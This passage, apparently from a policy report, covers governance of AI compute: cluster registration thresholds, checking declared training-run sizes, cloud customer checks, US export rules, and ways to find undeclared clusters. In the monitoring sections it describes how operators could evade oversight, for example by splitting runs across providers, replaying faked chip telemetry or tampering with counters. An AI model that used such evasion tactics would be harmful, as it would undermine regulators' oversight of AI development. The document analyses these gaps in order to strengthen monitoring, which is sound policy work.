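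If the owner sold the 60,000 old H100s in lots of 1,000, there could soon be 60 new mid-sized clusters. The seller should have to name the buyers, and each buyer should register its own cluster.

An owner with several sites should register all of them once their combined capacity passes the threshold. A company with twenty sites of 5,000 H100s each would have had nothing to report under the 2023 order, and would have had to report under the 2024 proposal only if fast links joined the sites. Epoch AI would list twenty clusters. A rule based on the owner's total would cover the company however its sites were connected, provided that parent companies had to include their subsidiaries. It would also create extra work for large, loosely run organisations. With a limit of 16 H100s, a university where three departments had each bought an eight-chip server would have to register, though its central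 office might not know about the servers.

### Adding a memory limit

A rule based on the owner's total works only if officials know who owns each site. Rahman (2026), a researcher at MIRI, warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that training can be spread over sites that each fall below a registration threshold. Rahman therefore recommends adding a memory limit to the capacity limit in the draft treaty.

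The proposed limit is 1,280 gigabytes of memory on the AI chips, which is what 16 H100s have at 80 gigabytes each. An owner would have to register a cluster that exceeded either this limit or the one on chip speed. Chips must hold a model in memory while they train it, and two chips of the same speed can have very different amounts of memory. If the law limits only speed, a small site may be able to work on a larger model than the law's drafters expected. A memory limit would force anyone using unregistered sites to train a smaller model or operate more sites. This would make evasion more expensive, and each extra site would need staff who might report it, though Rahman doesn't expect the limit to make evasion impossible.

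Scher and colleagues' current text includes the limit. The Bureau's objection that a memory test would need confidential data is also weaker now, because manufacturers advertise how much memory their AI chips have.

Rahman expects little burden on anyone else, since research workstations, single eight-chip H100 servers and typical graphics farms all stay below 1,280 gigabytes. This expectation holds for H100s, but newer chips have more memory, and the amount is rising quickly. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes, so a lab with two eight-chip H200 servers would have to register, while a lab with two eight-chip H100 servers would not. A single eight-chip Blackwell server exceeds both limits.

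If registration meant only a yearly form, the memory limit would place little burden on those labs, but the treaty would also subject them to monitoring. A domestic register could use the same method with a higher threshold. For a threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents, the matching memory limit would be 80,000 gigabytes, which about 570 H200s would exceed.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

A fixed performance threshold covers smaller and smaller installations as chips improve. A thousand H100s fill dozens of racks, but about 440 Blackwells have the same 16-bit speed and fit in seven. The alternative is to tie the threshold to the largest clusters. Epoch AI did this for systems built from 2017 to 2024, setting its cut-off at 1% of the largest known cluster.

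For later systems, Epoch AI fixed the cut-off at 1,000 H100s, which was 1% of the leading cluster at the end of 2024. If it had kept the 1% rule, the cut-off would already be nearly 15,000. At the current rate of growth, it would pass 100,000 in about a year and a half, and every mid-sized cluster built after that would be exempt. The University of Texas's machine could go from clearly above the cut-off to far below it without becoming any less capable, because Elon Musk had bought more chips in Memphis.

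Like developers, owners would find a moving threshold hard to plan around. A company that orders chips in January and switches them on in September needs to know which month's threshold applies. Officials could solve most of this problem by publishing one figure a year, though the record more than triples in that time.

Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the purpose of the register. If officials want to watch only the few leading companies, the threshold should rise as the largest clusters grow. If they are worried about what a given amount of hardware can do, it should stay fixed or even fall, because better algorithms make the same chips more useful. A register could do both, with a fixed threshold of perhaps 1,000 H100-equivalents for a short entry and a higher, rising one for audits and detailed reports. Harvard's expanded cluster would then need only a short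 entry, while Colossus 2 would also be subject to audits and detailed reports.

Any fixed number will still need revision. Biden told the Commerce Secretary to update the order's technical conditions regularly. Export officials have been revising theirs for decades, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) was already changing the legal definition of a supercomputer. In 1998 officials raised the main control level for computers from 260 to 2,000 million theoretical operations per second. But they repeatedly forgot to change a related limit of 500 in another section of the same regulations.

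## How clusters and training runs can be monitored

To know whether cluster owners are following the law, officials need to check declarations, such as a developer's claim that a training run stayed just below a threshold. They also need to search for undeclared clusters and training runs, which is much harder because they have no name, address or set of figures to start from.

### Checking the size of a declared run

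One way to estimate the total number of operations in a training run is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

The other way is to multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' rated speed and their utilisation.

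Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in 2024, to try both. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta also reported 30.84 million hours of H100 time, equivalent to 16,384 chips running for 78 days, and utilisation of around 40%:

(30.84 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s) × 0.4 = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

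The two results are about 16% apart. Erben and colleagues give a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, which includes the extra computation needed to process long texts. All three figures are about four times the European threshold, so the choice of method doesn't affect whether the total exceeds it.

The choice of method could make a difference to a smaller run. Erben and colleagues cite a finding that the two methods can disagree by up to a factor of two. The Swiss model Apertus took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP by its developers' count, and an estimate twice as high would put it over the European threshold. A law should therefore specify which method to use, because otherwise developers near the threshold will choose whichever gives the lower number.

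Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method. It works for any training technique, and reporting chip-hours reveals less about a model than reporting its size and the amount of training data. But it is hard to use on a shared university cluster, because current tools can't measure utilisation separately when several jobs run on the same chip. It also misses any computation the developer bought on somebody else's machines. The parameter method lets a developer calculate total computation before training starts. For models that use only part of their network for each token, the calculation should include only the parameters in use.

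A regulator can also ask for both estimates and compare them. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that the developer had broken the rules. That threshold is very lenient if honest estimates differ by no more than a factor of two, and a regulator could reasonably start asking questions at threefold.

Electricity use provides another check on declared chip-hours. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, Meta's run would have used about 43 million kilowatt-hours. A developer that declared only half of its chip-hours would have to explain why it had used twice the electricity those hours required.

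Regulators could also use a model's test scores to estimate how much compute it needed. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models that developers have declared to be well below the threshold. However, distillation and reinforcement learning can raise a model's scores with relatively little extra compute, so a surprisingly high score justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that the declaration was false.

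These checks are good at catching mistakes and careless lies. But a developer who makes up a chip count can also make up a parameter count to match, so the regulator needs records from someone other than the developer.

### What a cloud company can see

If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company has such records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what these companies already collect and how a customer might get around it.

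| Data | Do cloud companies collect it? | What it can show | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Who the customer is | Yes, with false details |
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Whether a job looks like training | Yes, but the job would probably run slower |
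| Activity inside each server | Some do | A closer estimate of the compute used | Yes, but the job would probably run slower |
| Code and training data | Not normally | What the customer is training | They are already private |

A regulator can use a cloud customer's bill to estimate an upper limit on the customer's computation. For example, a customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days can perform about 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The bill doesn't show whether the customer trained one large model, trained 50 small ones or ran a chatbot, but power and network data help to distinguish these uses. In a large training run, thousands of chips work at a steady rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic outside the cluster.

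Software can learn to recognise such patterns. Heim and colleagues describe classifiers that researchers trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing centre. The best classifier distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. However, the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves under controlled conditions, and even a 5% error rate would produce many false alarms. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs a month, 20 of which need reporting. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would flag 19 of those 20, along with 49 jobs that did not need reporting.

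Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking large customers to declare what they are doing, using the classifier to check the declaration, and having a person follow up any mismatch. They also want cloud companies to record how fast a customer is computing, as well as the total amount of computation. For example, a developer could rent 10,000 H100s from each of three companies for ten days at a time, moving the partly trained model from one to the next. No company would see more than about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, although the whole run would exceed the European threshold. But each could tell from the speed that the customer had enough chips to reach the threshold within a month, which is a good reason to ask whether the run started or will continue elsewhere.

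### Know-your-customer rules

Such questions are useful only if the cloud company knows who the customer is. Banks have long had to identify their customers to prevent money laundering, and a similar rule for compute would require cloud companies to check who a large customer is, who ultimately owns it and what it wants the chips for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold. The cloud company wouldn't have to look at the customer's code or data to do this.

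The number of customers affected depends heavily on the threshold. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, and few customers buy that much. A run of 10^23 FLOP takes about 70,000 H100-hours, which a start-up with 1,000 rented chips uses in three days. Cloud companies could thoroughly investigate every customer above the higher threshold, but with the lower one they would probably have to settle for a form and a company registration number.

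The US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind in January 2024. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024), the rule would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and determine whether they were using US data centres to train AI models. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, listed the rule as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The rule would not have covered American customers, though Heim and colleagues argue that the government should also know about large training runs by domestic developers.

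American policy since then has focused on China. The January 2026 conditions for some chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register (2026), require the buyer to screen its users and block unauthorised remote access. In June, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act. The news agency IANS reports in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) that the bill would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. A voluntary scheme might produce useful tips, but a customer with something to hide could look for a cloud company that doesn't take part.

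A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is much stricter. The Commerce Department had said since 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips could therefore rent them in another country. The Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions this way.

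Under the rule, anyone who exports or passes on advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across data centres linked to share work. An earlier analysis, Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, equates 790 million of these units with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The new threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, less than a hundredth of the cluster threshold in President Biden's order.

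Operators of mid-sized clusters outside the United States now have a strong reason to find out where their customers' parent companies are based. But the rule doesn't require them to ask what those customers are training. A European start-up could also rent 5,000 chips without triggering it.

Customer checks also do not help when a cluster's owner is its user. Heim and colleagues would count a company such as Meta, which supplies its own compute, as a compute provider with the same duties as a cloud company. This would close a legal loophole, but Meta would be reporting on itself. The problem is worse for mid-sized clusters, because many belong to universities, hospitals and developers such as Mistral, and no outside company keeps records of their work.

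### Searching for undeclared clusters

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a map of known clusters to help find owners who haven't come forward. The map would be based on public announcements, compulsory reports and large chip sales. Satellite images, electricity data and other intelligence could add clusters that those sources miss. The sizes in the table are rough estimates, based on a cluster's power draw, the number of servers it needs and the number of people likely to know about it.

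| Method | Stops working below about | What defeats it at larger sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 10,000 H100s (14 megawatts) | A shared building |
| Electricity data | 1,000 H100s (1.4 megawatts) | A shared meter or private generators |
| Chip sales records | 100 H100s (about 13 servers) | Resale and smuggling |
| Whistleblowers | 100 H100s | A loyal or frightened staff |
| Inspections | No minimum | Not knowing the address |

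Satellites are good at finding new campuses with their own substations and rows of cooling equipment. Infrared images can show how much heat a building gives off, but not whether it comes from GPUs or ordinary servers. A cluster of 10,000 H100s in a purpose-built hall might be visible, while the same chips in one wing of a large commercial data centre would look like part of its normal operations.

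Electricity companies can measure consumption more accurately than a satellite can, but they can't tell what the power is used for. Ansari points out that climate simulations and financial modelling can also draw a lot of power for a long time, and found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training. Training can also draw fairly little power. The open model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is less than a large supermarket can use. Sixteen H100s draw about 22 kilowatts, the same as one of the faster electric car chargers.

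Sales records are more promising because few factories make advanced chips (fewer than two dozen in 2023, according to a count Ansari cites). A seller should notice an order for 10,000 chips, but a cluster of 1,000 is only 125 eight-chip servers, which a buyer could collect in small lots from several dealers. Customs data can reveal suspicious trade routes but not where the chips ended up. A register of chip owners would help track new chips, but officials would have to find existing chips before they could register them.

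A chip could also help to prove where it is. A server at a known location sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within about 300 kilometres of the server. Ansari reports an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. This is a cheap way to check that a chip sold to Singapore hasn't gone to another continent, but it can't show whether the chip is on its own or connected to 999 others.

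Inspectors can count chips in a cluster of any size, and Ansari rates inspections as ready to use now, but the number of sites makes them difficult. If a regulator visited a random tenth of registered clusters each year, an owner would have a 19% chance of a visit within two years. That may be enough to encourage owners to fill in their forms honestly, but it is weak protection against someone who needs only a few months to finish an illegal training run. Inspectors also can't tell what a cluster did last month unless someone kept records.

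Employees are more likely to know what a cluster is doing. The EU's AI Act applies existing EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, and Erben and colleagues suggest extending such protection to the staff of cloud companies as well as developers. Anonymity is harder to preserve in a small lab than at a site with 200 workers, because if only three people know about a cluster, its owner can probably guess who reported it.

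A thousand H100s in a rented hall of an ordinary data centre could escape nearly all of these methods. Satellite images would show an ordinary roof, the electricity company would bill the landlord for the whole building, and the servers might have come from a dealer. But the landlord would know that one tenant was paying for 1.4 megawatts, so a list of tenants would probably reveal more mid-sized clusters than better satellite images would, and would cost much less. An owner with its own building could still avoid being listed, which is one reason MIRI's draft treaty would move small clusters into monitored facilities.

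### Records that chips could keep

In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips record what they train. Software built into each chip would periodically save a copy of the model's parameters and calculate a "hash" of them, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about the model. The chip would store the hash or send it to a trusted server.

The developer would keep a full record of its declared training runs, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would collect hashes from a sample of chips and look for them in this record. An undeclared run would leave hashes that matched nothing there. Inspectors would also repeat short stretches of training to confirm that the declared data and code produced the recorded versions of the model. This could be done on a neutral cluster that both sides trusted, so the developer wouldn't have to hand over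 its secrets.

Sampling makes this practical for a large run. If a hidden run uses a tenth of a company's chips, checking 30 chips at random gives a 96% chance of including at least one used in the run. But if a hidden run uses 1,000 of a country's million chips, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance, and they would need a complete list of the country's chips to sample from. Catching mid-sized runs therefore takes many more checks than catching the largest ones, even if the technology works perfectly.

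A full system for monitoring clusters and training runs doesn't exist yet, and Erben and colleagues say that putting one in place would take a worldwide effort by governments, chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement. Most of the methods that are ready depend on people or existing business records, while those that could satisfy a suspicious government still need research.

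| Method | State of readiness | How an owner could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | In use | Own the chips, or rent from several companies |
| Recognising training from power and network data | Ready if customers cooperate | Make training look like other work |
| Customer identity checks | Feasible soon | Split the work between companies or countries |
| Locating chips by signal delay | Feasible soon | Special equipment to fake the location |
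| Performance counters on today's chips | In use for debugging | Interfere with the software that reads them |
| Tamper-resistant operation counters | No working prototype | Physical tampering |
| Shavit's logs and repeat training | Needs research | Use chips missing from the register |
| Secure processing that proves what a chip ran | Sold for single chips, not yet for large clusters | Exploit flaws in the secure hardware |

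The H100 can already count its own operations. These counters are meant to help engineers find faults, so they offer little protection against an owner who wants to change the figures. One design for a more secure counter would put 10,000 tiny security circuits on each chip, taking up less than 1% of an H100. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began now, enough would be in use between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Universities and small firms often keep old hardware or buy it second-hand, so their clusters would probably be among the last to change.

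Ansari argues for hardware that shows when somebody has tampered with it, much as nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras. A broken seal gives inspectors a reason to visit, even though it doesn't show what the owner did, so complete protection against tampering may not be necessary.

### Starting with the readings chips already report

A more modest proposal from 2026 would begin with the measurements that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Public research clusters would publish these readings with a note of what each job was, and researchers would use them to develop monitoring methods and try to defeat them. The eventual goal is a shared set of measurement standards.

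Some evidence suggests that chip telemetry can reveal training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari sampled telemetry readings once a second, without slowing the chips or looking at the model or its data. Their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy across different hardware when the operator was honest.

A dishonest operator could cheat easily, because the readings come from software the operator controls. It could save the readings from a week of ordinary chatbot use and replay them while training a model. The building's electricity meter would expose an operator who claimed that busy chips were idle, but not one who replaced the readings from one demanding job with those from another. Sensors outside the chip could pick up its electromagnetic emissions. Emissions are harder to fake, but they can also leak the design of the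 model, which its owner may have good reasons to keep private.

Public clusters are still a sensible place to start monitoring. Leading AI companies are unlikely to publish what each of their large jobs was, and individual researchers know what their own jobs were but don't work at that scale. Alps, the Swiss machine that trained Apertus, has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, and its users already publish their models and training data. A voluntary monitoring scheme would mostly cover people whom nobody is worried about, and a company could join it to look responsible while avoiding real inspection. These problems would be serious if a government relied on the scheme for enforcement, but not if researchers used it to learn which monitoring methods fail.

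### Privacy, cost and jurisdiction

Closer monitoring is also more intrusive. A regulator can see a customer's total chip-hours without learning much about its business, but detailed records of activity inside the servers might reveal something about the customer's data, as Heim and colleagues warn. Cloud companies also normally promise not to inspect code. Foreign governments and hospitals may be reluctant to rent from an American company that reports on them to Washington. As a reasonable compromise, the cloud company could keep the detailed records for a limited time and send officials only the totals above a threshold, unless an investigation requires more.

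Monitoring through billing records takes little extra work because cloud companies already have the figures. A university would have to start recording its own cluster's use consistently, although a yearly total of chip-hours shouldn't be much trouble. Detailed logs are a bigger burden for the largest sites. Erben and colleagues estimate that something breaks about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips, and they would let owners report averages instead of a log for every chip. At the same failure rate, a cluster of 1,000 chips would have a fault about every two days, so a full record would be much easier to keep.

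No regulator can monitor every cluster that matters to it. Around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues. The European Commission can demand documents from any developer that offers a model in the EU. But to order a data centre in Texas to hand over its records, it would need the American government's cooperation or a law that applied abroad, which other countries might resist. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary alternative in which a developer asks its cloud company to confirm the figures. Honest developers would find this easy, and the Commission could look more closely at those that refused.

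The United States has more influence abroad because it can attach conditions to American chips, as the November rule does. Responsibility for overseeing a single training run can still be split between governments. If a French start-up rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, the Commission can ask the start-up how much compute it used and the United States can decide whether more chips may go to the data centre, but only Malaysia can send inspectors there.
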